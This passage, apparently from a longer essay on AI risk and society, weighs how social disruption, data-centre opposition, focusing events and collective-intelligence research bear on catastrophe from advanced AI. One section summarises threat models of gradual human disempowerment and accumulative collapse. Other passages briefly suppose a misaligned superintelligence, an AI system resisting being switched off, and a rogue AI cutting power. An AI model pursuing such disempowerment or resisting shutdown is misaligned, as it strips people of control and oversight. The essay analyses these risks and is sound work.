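Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world would have had about 13 percent fewer infections if trust in government everywhere had been at least as high as in Denmark, which ranked higher on trust than about three-quarters of countries. For trust between people, the figure was about 40 percent. Both calculations assume that higher trust leads to fewer infections.

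Trust may explain only part of the difference in infection rates, or none of it. Countries with high trust also tend to be richer and better governed, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. Trust in government accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in infection rates between countries (Edelman's *Pandemic trust saves lives*), and most remained unexplained. More importantly for the argument about disruption, the study compared countries that had differed for a long time and did not follow any country through a sudden loss of trust. People sometimes cooperate more after a disaster, so a shock could have a different effect from decades of corruption.

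A modest loss of cooperation could turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one. Suppose that each person with a new disease would infect three others, and that protective measures cut transmission by 85 percent among people who follow them. If 80 percent of people comply, each case leads to about 0.96 new cases and the outbreak slowly dies out. If 70 percent comply, each case leads to about 1.2, and after ten rounds of infection there are about seven times as many new cases as at the start.

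Distrust therefore matters most for engineered pathogens. Protection against misaligned AI depends much more on a few companies and regulators than on the public. Trust can even be harmful if the authorities are wrong, since people who trust a reckless government are less likely to stop it.

### Three theories of how the damage builds up

Three theories describe different ways these dangers could combine. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2023 that institutions would fail before superintelligence arrived. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence that might never look like a crisis.

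| | What fails first | Visible upheaval? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Institutions, as the economy speeds up | Yes, and early | Weakened institutions mishandle superintelligence |
| Kasirzadeh | The resilience of many connected systems | Builds up, then a sudden collapse | A shock causes a collapse that cannot be reversed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The economy's and the state's need for people | Not necessarily | People permanently lose influence over both |

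The Foundation for American Innovation's argument depends on rapid economic growth arriving before superintelligence. Once AI matched human experts, companies could copy it into billions of artificial workers. In the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth, doubling both workers and capital (machines and buildings) doubles output. The main limit on growth would be how fast companies could build capital, and the economy might go through thousands of years' worth of growth in months. Governments would have to cope with this first, and if they then mishandled superintelligence, it would probably be because they had already mishandled the earlier change.

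A company might instead use AI to improve AI inside its own laboratory and reach superintelligence before the rest of the economy had changed much. Events up to late 2026 fit this possibility fairly well. Rendall and colleagues say that AI agents were already crucial to AI engineering, while displacement elsewhere was still small. If that continued, society might be fairly calm when the most dangerous systems arrived, and social disruption would have contributed little to the risk.

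Kasirzadeh contrasts accumulative risk with the usual "decisive" kind, in which a superintelligence causes a catastrophe in one abrupt event. To illustrate accumulative risk, she imagines a 2035 in which people can no longer tell fakes from real recordings, governments watch everyone and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. None of these problems threatens civilisation by itself. Then a cyberattack using AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation obstructs the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while each government is busy with its own crisis.

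Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That example shows that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. She offers the scenario as an illustration, and wants researchers to test the theory with computer simulations.

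Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight and run the administration, and companies need workers and customers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, every state could become like an oil state. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not, and the winners could use their wealth to change laws and culture in their favour.

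This could happen while the economy grew, crime fell and public services improved. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. In this theory, then, a society can be calm and still be in danger. The theory also raises a problem with welfare, the most obvious way to prevent unrest. If people depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes, power shifts from them to the government.

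In the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, each harm makes the next one worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies they disliked and changed how societies used them. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and resist, and answer that the same pressures would weaken every means of resistance at once. Their answer is more convincing for the end of the process than for the beginning, when voters and workers would still have most of their power.

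Jedlička also argues that people may react in advance to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. The largest disruption could then come before the technology people fear. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home, which seems to have come from fear of extinction, is a small example.

### Would a calm society be any safer?

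A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone in a calm society just as easily as in a disrupted one. If so, it may seem pointless to worry about riots and unemployment when researchers could be working on AI alignment.

The usual reply is that calm matters earlier, when people decide whether and how to build superintelligence. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence would have a 90 percent chance of causing extinction, whatever the state of society. If a calm society has a 10 percent chance of building one and a disrupted society has a 15 percent chance, disruption raises the risk of extinction from 9 percent to 13.5 percent.

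The reply works only if care makes a difference. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, careful developers will fail too, unless they are careful enough not to build the system. The reply also depends on disruption affecting the people who make the decisions, and a well-funded laboratory could carry on much as before while the country around it was in turmoil. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake were reacting to competitors and to the possible closure of their unit, not to unrest. Disruption would be most likely to make AI developers careless if it put them under similar pressure, for instance by frightening their investors or convincing their government that it must not fall behind.

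## How public opposition and shocks can reduce the danger

A frightened public might force AI developers to slow down, although fear of losing a race might push them to hurry. A shock can also break a political deadlock, and people often treat one another better than usual in a crisis. It is therefore unclear whether social disruption raises or lowers the overall risk of catastrophe.

### Votes against data centres

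On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They sided against development in 40 of them, according to a J.P. Morgan count reported by Cameron. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that more than half the measures were in Ohio. Voters sided with development only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a large data centre, residents approved an outright ban. They also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project, according to *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026).

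Several measures in Illinois were only advisory. The results probably overstate national opposition, because places that dislike data centres are more likely to hold a vote on them.

Many councils acted without a vote. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them from that year. Some councils acted before anyone had proposed a data centre in their area. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town across the state line, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

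Data Center Watch also counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The figures below come from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Herrera.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | At least 45 | $68 billion |

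The investment at risk is large, but the count includes late projects as well as cancelled ones, so much of it may still go ahead. For comparison, Moody's expected the six largest builders to spend about $785 billion on all their capital projects in 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *'Capital alone no longer clears a site'*). Many projects would have been late anyway. Perhaps half of those due to open in 2026 would miss their dates, and trouble getting electricity was a big reason (Denning 2026, *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*).

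### Does opposition slow frontier AI or move it?

Blocking a project slows the development of the most capable AI models only if nobody builds the same computing power elsewhere. Miklian found that restrictions were most likely to prevent construction if a county adopted them within six months of a project's announcement. But this finding doesn't show where the developers went next, and about six in seven American counties had no restrictions.

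Developers can respond to local opposition by moving. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that went to a neighbouring state after meeting opposition in Memphis. Some projects go ahead despite opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks. Investors quoted in Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) thought that plenty of states would stay open to them.

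Distance is a small obstacle for work that can tolerate delays in sending data, including much of the training of new models. A modelling study, *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), found that choosing distant sites for such work could cut construction costs by more than 40 percent. But building data centres abroad may be harder than it looks. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) lists opposition in Chile, India, Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia.

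A rough calculation shows how much construction would have to stop. Suppose that the world's computing power for AI grows 2.5 times a year, in line with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for running models. If a year-long halt removes a share s of the new capacity and nobody replaces it, the delay in years is:

delay = 1 − ln(2.5 − 1.5s) / ln 2.5

The United States has about 74.5 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, according to Epoch AI data quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If it also gets that share of new capacity, a nationwide halt would delay growth in the world's computing power by about eight months. A halt in one average state would delay it by less than four days, though a halt in Texas or Virginia would delay it by much more. AI progress would be delayed less in each case, since researchers would keep improving algorithms.

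Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental effects and worries about its catastrophic risks, cites an even lower estimate from Arvind Narayanan, who put the delay from one state's year-long ban at five to ten hours. Masley adds that companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen sites, and that he knew of no local decision that had blocked one. That could change, because Morgan Stanley analysts found that opposition rises faster than a project's size, so the largest sites may become the hardest to approve. The analysts did not expect a federal moratorium.

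### Would slower construction make AI safer?

Delay makes the transition safer only if people use the time to prepare, and most opponents of data centres are not asking for safer models. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) interprets the opposition as a stand-in for wider anger at AI, because a poll run by a consultancy that advises AI labs found that few opponents lived near a data centre. But people who live far away can still worry about their electricity bills, and polls cited by Brookings found much the same practical complaints that protesters made. A company could settle many of those complaints by paying for its own power stations, without changing how it tests its models.

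Masley thinks blocking data centers would have a neutral or somewhat negative effect on safety. Scarce computing power would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while companies kept training new models, so the public would know less about what the models could do. Politicians could also take credit for being tough on AI by banning data centers, and then feel less need to regulate the models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the left, calling for democratic oversight of AI instead of a pause in data center construction.

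Masley is unsure, and the effect on politicians could be the opposite. A politician who has won votes by opposing AI companies over data centres may be more willing to oppose them over safety testing. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor after promising a moratorium, but by September Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided elections. The opposition's effect on safety probably depends more on what politicians learn from it than on how many data centres it stops.

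### Focusing events and policy windows

A sudden shock can change policy faster than years of campaigning. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. He found that the problems officials pay attention to, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop largely separately. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change. Reform can then pass if somebody connects the problem to a proposal that politicians will accept. Windows close quickly, so someone usually has to have prepared the proposal beforehand.

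Thomas Birkland studied shocks in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm is concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and passed a law within 18 months of the accident. But Birkland found that many disasters changed little. Hurricanes had less effect on policy than earthquakes, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for reform after earthquakes.

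The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most encouraging precedent for people who hope a frightening event will make AI safer. During the crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", which began working that August. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

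Kingdon's theory fits the treaty well. The problem was already familiar, because people had worried about radioactive fallout since the 1950s. American and British negotiators had also proposed a draft ban on tests everywhere except underground in August 1962, two months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis changed the politics. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had both seen how close they had come to war, and each now had a reason to show that they could work together.

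The crisis was probably not the only cause of the treaty. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which made an agreement with the West more attractive. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban because they could not agree on inspections, and the nuclear powers went on to conduct more tests underground than they ever had above ground. The crisis led to a safer way to communicate, but it also enlarged the arms race by giving Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles, so that they would not have to back down again.

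A shock can also help a bad proposal become law. US President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had little time to study it, and only one senator voted against it. Some of its provisions gave the Justice Department powers it had wanted before the attacks. The government later relied on the Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015 a court ruled that the Act had never authorised the programme, which Congress ended that year.

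The urgency was as real in 2001 as in 1962, but the shock made it risky for politicians to object, and the people harmed did not know that the government was collecting their records. After a serious AI accident, officials might likewise adopt whatever plan was ready, whether mandatory safety testing or a secret military programme.

### Do people cooperate after a disaster?

Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, and his colleagues found that people rarely fled in panic during disasters, although films and official plans often assume that people panic. They also found that looting was uncommon after natural disasters and that survivors did much of the early rescue work themselves.

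The psychologist John Drury argues that strangers help one another in emergencies because a common danger makes them see themselves as one group. For *Everyone for Themselves?* (2009), Drury, Cocking and Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. Those who had felt a strong bond with the crowd recalled more helping and less selfishness. The sample was small and the survivors were relying on memory, but the results agree with those of the earlier field research.

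Officials may behave worse than the public. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess used the term "elite panic" for leaders fearing public panic, causing panic in others, or panicking themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor moved about 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters. Many reports of violence turned out to be false or exaggerated. American police agencies that treat complaints about electricity bills as signs of extremism could be making the same kind of mistake over AI.

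These findings apply much less well to job loss. Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes argued that communities avoid conflict after natural disasters because people mostly agree about what happened and what to do next. In riots, they argued, people lack that agreement and looting is common. Sociologists have found similar divisions when a company is to blame for a disaster. Years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Picou, Marshall and Gill described the affected fishing towns in Alaska as "corrosive" communities, where lawsuits prolonged people's distress and damaged their relationships.

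The classic study of mass unemployment found that people withdrew more than they banded together or revolted. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Residents had more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. More of them also reported their neighbours to the authorities for working while claiming benefits, and these reports were often wrong.

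Displacement by AI would probably resemble Marienthal or Alaska more than a flood, because it would be slow, some people would profit from it, and people would disagree about who was to blame. A power cut caused by a rogue AI system would be closer to a natural disaster, at least for the first few days, and neighbours would probably help one another.

### When stability protects bad arrangements

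Preventing unrest can also prevent the reform of unjust or dangerous arrangements. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck studied England's Swing riots of 1830. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the 1831 election. Voters who had been close to riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. The Act enlarged the electorate and gave seats to new industrial towns, but farm labourers, who had done most of the rioting, still could not vote.

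In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued more generally that small groups in a long-stable society gradually organise to protect their own incomes, and that their lobbying makes the society slower to adapt. He thought West Germany and Japan had grown quickly after 1945 partly because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed such groups. Both countries were also rebuilding and adopting existing technology from abroad, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth Olson's theory explains.

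If AI companies became rich enough to shape the laws that govern them, those laws would be easier to keep in place if the public stayed calm. But disruption doesn't necessarily lead to better laws. Omar Wasow found in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s increased white support in nearby areas for the Democrats, the party more sympathetic to civil rights. Violent protests reduced that support, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election for Richard Nixon. In England in 1831, by contrast, violence pushed voters towards reform. Supporters of a cause therefore can't count on violence to help it, and violence also harms its victims.

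### Which kinds of disruption raise or lower the risk

Disruption is most likely to lower the risk when it makes people notice a danger without weakening their ability to respond. A small AI accident that alarmed both the American and Chinese governments might do this, especially if researchers already had a workable agreement to offer them. Peaceful protest that demanded specific controls on frontier models might also do this. Local opposition to data centres probably has only a small effect on the risk, in either direction, unless it leads to national limits or to rules for the models themselves.

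Sudden mass displacement is more likely to raise the risk, since it would divide people and strain governments without helping them learn how to make AI safer. Political violence also tends to raise it by giving leaders a reason to take emergency powers. A shock that each government blames on its rival could speed up the race between them. Epistemic disruption would make even a useful warning less effective, because a focusing event works only if people broadly agree that it happened.

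The response to a shock could also come too late. The nuclear test ban came about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, even though negotiators already had a draft, and a delay of that length might be too long during an intelligence explosion.

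## When a group judges better than its members

If the response to a shock may come too late, people need to recognise dangers before any shock occurs. The proposal to improve collective intelligence starts from the old finding that a group can judge more accurately than most of its members. To do so, the group needs a method of aggregation, meaning a rule that combines many judgements into one, such as a vote or an average. It also needs members who know something about the question and make different mistakes, which is much harder to arrange.

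### The jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first "jury theorem" in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them right, and the majority decides. Each member is right with probability p, and one member's being right has no bearing on whether another is. If p is above one half, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For an odd number of members n, the chance is:

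P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k members are right. If three people are each right 55 percent of the time, all three are right in 16.6 percent of cases and exactly two in 40.8 percent, so the majority is right about 57 percent of the time. This small gain grows with the size of the group. A majority of 101 such people is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 99.9 percent.

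By the same arithmetic, a group does worse than its members when they are usually wrong. If each of the 101 people is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time. Adding more people lowers that figure further, so if a convincing fake misleads most voters, a bigger vote is more likely to produce the wrong answer.

Adding people can also make a group less accurate when they know less than the existing members. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time is more accurate alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 55 percent of the time, because the three together are right only 70 percent of the time. It would take about 70 of the less accurate people, all judging independently, to match the expert. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that whoever sets up a committee often can't tell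 who the experts are, which is a reason to include more people.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a given AI system would resist being switched off. How much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical progress depends partly on values, and philosophers disagree about whether a majority can be right or wrong about those.

### When people make the same mistakes

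Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they have still read the same news and heard the same witnesses, so misleading evidence misleads many of them at once.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, and concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Suppose the shared evidence is good in three cases out of four, and each person is then right 60 percent of the time. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading, and each person is right only 40 percent of the time. Overall, each person is still right 55 percent of the time. But a majority of 101 people is now right 74 percent of the time instead of 84, and no crowd, however large, can do better than 75 percent, because it will nearly always be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

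Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nearly all of their information came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Agreement between analysts added almost no evidence, because they were all relying on the same man.

For estimates of a quantity, such as a probability or a date, a simple formula shows how much shared error costs. Suppose n people make estimates whose errors have the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely they scatter around the truth. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, so that r is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rσ², and divides the total by n²:

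variance of the average = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term inside the brackets shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. At r = 0.2, the variance can't fall below a fifth of σ², which is what five independent people would achieve. The table shows how many independent people each crowd is equivalent to.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | A huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
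| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.2, going from a hundred people to a million barely helps, whereas halving the correlation would double the number of independent people the million are equivalent to. A panel on AI risk would therefore gain more from members who learned about the subject in different ways than from more members of the same few laboratories. The formula also assumes that errors cancel out over many questions. If everybody always underestimates the pace of AI progress, the average estimate will also be too low.

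### Diversity and the crowd's error

The economist and political scientist Scott Page popularised another way to describe the same effect. For any set of estimates:

crowd's error = average individual error − diversity

The crowd's error is the squared distance between the average estimate and the truth. The average individual error is the mean squared distance between individual estimates and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between individual estimates and the average estimate.

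Say a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 120 and 150. Their squared errors are 100, 400 and 2,500, which average 1,000. The average guess is 120, and the guesses lie 30, 0 and 30 away from it, so diversity is (900 + 0 + 900)/3, or 600. The crowd's error is 1,000 − 600 = 400, which matches the squared distance from 120 to 100. The equation is an algebraic identity rather than a finding about people, so it holds for every set of guesses. The crowd's error can therefore never exceed the average of the individual squared errors, but it can exceed the best guesser's. Here the person who guessed 90 was closer than the crowd.

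The equation doesn't prove that more diversity means less error, although people sometimes read it that way. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) explains that diversity and average individual error depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If the person who guessed 150 had guessed 180, diversity would have risen from 600 to 1,400, but the average individual error would have risen from 1,000 to 2,300. The crowd's error would have more than doubled, to 900. Diversity helps when it comes from people knowing different things rather than from wild guessing.

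### Can diversity make up for ability?

In 2004, Page and Lu Hong made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability" when a group is searching for a solution and its members can build on each other's progress. Romaniega gives an example with four possible solutions, ranked from a (worst) to d (best). One solver can improve a to b and c to d, but gets stuck at b. Another can only improve b to c. Starting from a, the two reach d by taking turns, while any number of copies of the more able solver would stop at b.

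Hong and Page backed the claim with a computer simulation in which solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points for the one with the highest value. Each solver had its own three step lengths, between 1 and 20, which made 6,840 possible solvers. A solver stopped when none of its steps led to a higher value. Ten solvers picked at random did better as a team than the ten that scored highest alone, which tended to get stuck at the same points.

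Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued is trivial. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes fails and that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution. Thompson illustrates it with six solvers and a die, where each roll picks one solver. A random team picked by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six, while an "able" team made up of the best 50 picks from 10,000 rolls will consist of 50 copies of the best solver. Under the theorem's assumptions, the random team unsurprisingly beats the team of copies, but this offers little guidance on whom to hire. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these teams did worse than the typical random team.

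Her objection to the theorem is convincing. The simulation is harder to dismiss, and several philosophers have defended it. But Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that its result depends on the values being random. When nearby points had similar values, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, a team of the best solvers could beat a diverse one. Real expertise usually carries over in this way. Romaniega found that the abler team also won in a model where one member of the diverse team sometimes made a solution worse. He chose those assumptions to make a point, though, much as Hong and Page had chosen theirs.

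Whether diversity or ability matters more probably depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, and ability matters more for solving hard technical problems. Governing AI involves both kinds of task. A diverse panel might better estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive, but finding a flaw in a safety test probably requires people who understand the test.

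### Does talking help?

Yang and Sandberg report that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether members of a group should communicate. Two studies are usually cited on opposite sides.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders it had in a year. Each student answered every question five times. Some saw the guesses of the others in their group of 12, some saw the group's average, and some saw neither. Seeing others' guesses or the average made students' answers more alike and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the group's average more accurate.

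Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that communication could make a group's estimates more accurate. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 for a series of estimation tasks. In groups where everyone was connected to the same number of people, the average guess became more accurate as people revised their guesses. In groups where one person was connected to everybody, the guesses moved towards that person's, so the group's accuracy depended on that person.

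The equal networks improved because people with better guesses tended to revise them less. The guesses about the jar of 100 sweets show how this works and how both studies can be right.

| What happens after the first guesses | New guesses | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90, 120, 150 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 105, 120, 135 | 550 | 150 | 400 |
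| The most accurate person stays put and the others move halfway to the average | 90, 120, 135 | 575 | 350 | 225 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who guessed 150 | 120, 135, 150 | 1,375 | 150 | 1,225 |

Lorenz and colleagues found that diversity falls whenever people revise their estimates. The crowd's judgment improves if those who know least revise most, and worsens if everyone follows someone influential who is wrong. This matters for a society under strain because threat-rigidity theory predicts that organisations facing a threat concentrate control in fewer hands. They would then be more like the centralised networks, and their performance would depend on who was in charge.

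A numerical guess also conveys unusually little. In a discussion people can give reasons, which help most when everybody can recognise a good one. A review, *Making better decisions in groups*, gives the example of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that 10 to 20 percent of people solve alone but about 70 percent of groups solve. If a fifth of people can solve it, two-thirds of randomly chosen groups of five will contain somebody who can, so the groups' success rate is about what one would expect if that person can usually persuade the rest.

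People cannot check the answers to many important questions about AI in this way. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may do worse than small ones on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is correct. In a debate about whether a new model is safe to release, the person who is right may be unable to prove it, and the most confident speaker may win. A prudent group would record everyone's judgement before the discussion starts, so that it can at least see how far its members' views moved and towards whose.

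### Are some groups generally better than others?

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reported that some groups are good at almost everything, as some people are. If so, governments could test committees and learn what makes the good ones good. The researchers gave 192 groups of two to five people, 699 people in all, a range of tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 to 44 percent of the variation in scores, about as much as general intelligence does in tests of individuals.

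In the first of their two studies, c also predicted how well a group would play checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, and did so much better than the members' own intelligence. Groups scored higher on c when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the emotion-reading test.

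This result was exciting because it is easier to change how a committee talks than how clever its members are. But *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that although every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the factor had succeeded, every independent attempt had failed at least partly. Across eight samples combined, the correlation between c and performance on other tasks was 0.26, half the original figure, which means that c accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance instead of 27 percent. The correlation for members' intelligence was even lower, at 0.06, but only five samples had measured it, and earlier reviews of group performance in general had found a correlation of 0.28.

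In a larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley's team (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together was about twice as important as how skilled they were, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) pointed out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the Woolley team's own research programme. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one.

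The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, describe research in which the single factor appeared only for tasks with one clear solution. They also doubt the photograph test, which partly measures vocabulary. Two members of the original camp have since come closer to the critics' view. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the data from the 22 studies and found three components: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

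It seems safe to say that how a group works together affects how well it does. It is much less clear that one score can measure this, and the evidence is weakest for open-ended problems, which include most decisions about superhuman AI.

### One defence against many catastrophes

Yang and Sandberg want to use this research to reduce many catastrophic risks at once, because containing a pandemic, preventing a nuclear war and making AI safe all depend on how well groups of people work.

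A small improvement in judgement could bring a large benefit. In the earlier example, three layers of protection each fail one time in ten. If better judgement cut each layer's failure rate from 10 to 8 percent, the chance of a threat getting past all three would fall by almost half, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

Yang and Sandberg give examples of collective intelligence at each stage of a disaster. Small, persistent groups of scientists warned the world about lead pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. In one contest, a team took under nine hours to find ten weather balloons scattered across the United States, by paying people for recruiting good searchers as well as for finding balloons. People might use similar methods to trace carriers of a disease. After a disaster, communities can preserve what they learned, as Japanese villages did with stones that mark where past tsunamis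 reached. Yang and Sandberg also mention prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, which pool judgements about future events.

Yang and Sandberg treat conflicting aims as less of an obstacle than most writers do. Each fish in a school senses only its own surroundings and prefers its own direction, yet the school responds to dangers that most of its members can't see. Yang and Sandberg conclude that differences are a resource if people find the right way to combine them. That is true of differences in information. But fish in a school all want to avoid the predator, whereas two governments racing to build superhuman AI may each want to win, and could keep racing even if they agreed on every fact.

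Some of the evidence is also weaker than their summary suggests. They describe a consensus that social processes matter more than members' skill, but the failed replications call that into question. They also cite Hong and Page without mentioning Thompson's objection. But they acknowledge that most studies involve routine tasks, such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis, and that researchers still need to test whether the findings hold in urgent, high-stakes situations.

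Some of these findings are more likely to hold than others. The mathematics of shared error applies to a parliament as much as to a jury, provided the question has an answer. The findings about conversation come from small groups, usually of strangers, who worked together for a few hours at most, so they might carry over to a crisis meeting of six ministers. They are a much poorer guide to a decision that passes through several departments, companies and governments over months, where people may have reasons to hide what they know. In laboratory studies, the students, or at least the researchers, also find out whether the answers were right, but a government that delays a dangerous AI system may never find out what would have happened otherwise, so it has little to learn from.

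Better collective intelligence could also add to the danger. A company that combines its engineers' knowledge more effectively may build superhuman AI sooner, and terrorists can pool what they know too. The argument is therefore strongest for groups whose job is to notice and prevent harm, such as regulators, safety teams and public-health agencies.

### When everyone asks the same AI

In a society under pressure, many people may turn to the same few AI models for help. This would make their errors more alike, which raises r. The effect is easy to miss because each person's judgement may improve.

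Suppose, using invented numbers, that the errors in people's estimates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 between any two people. Each person then averages their estimate with the answer of the same AI model, whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

| | Variance of each person's error | Correlation between errors | Independent, unaided people that a huge crowd is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
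| No AI | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| AI with the same error variance as a person | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
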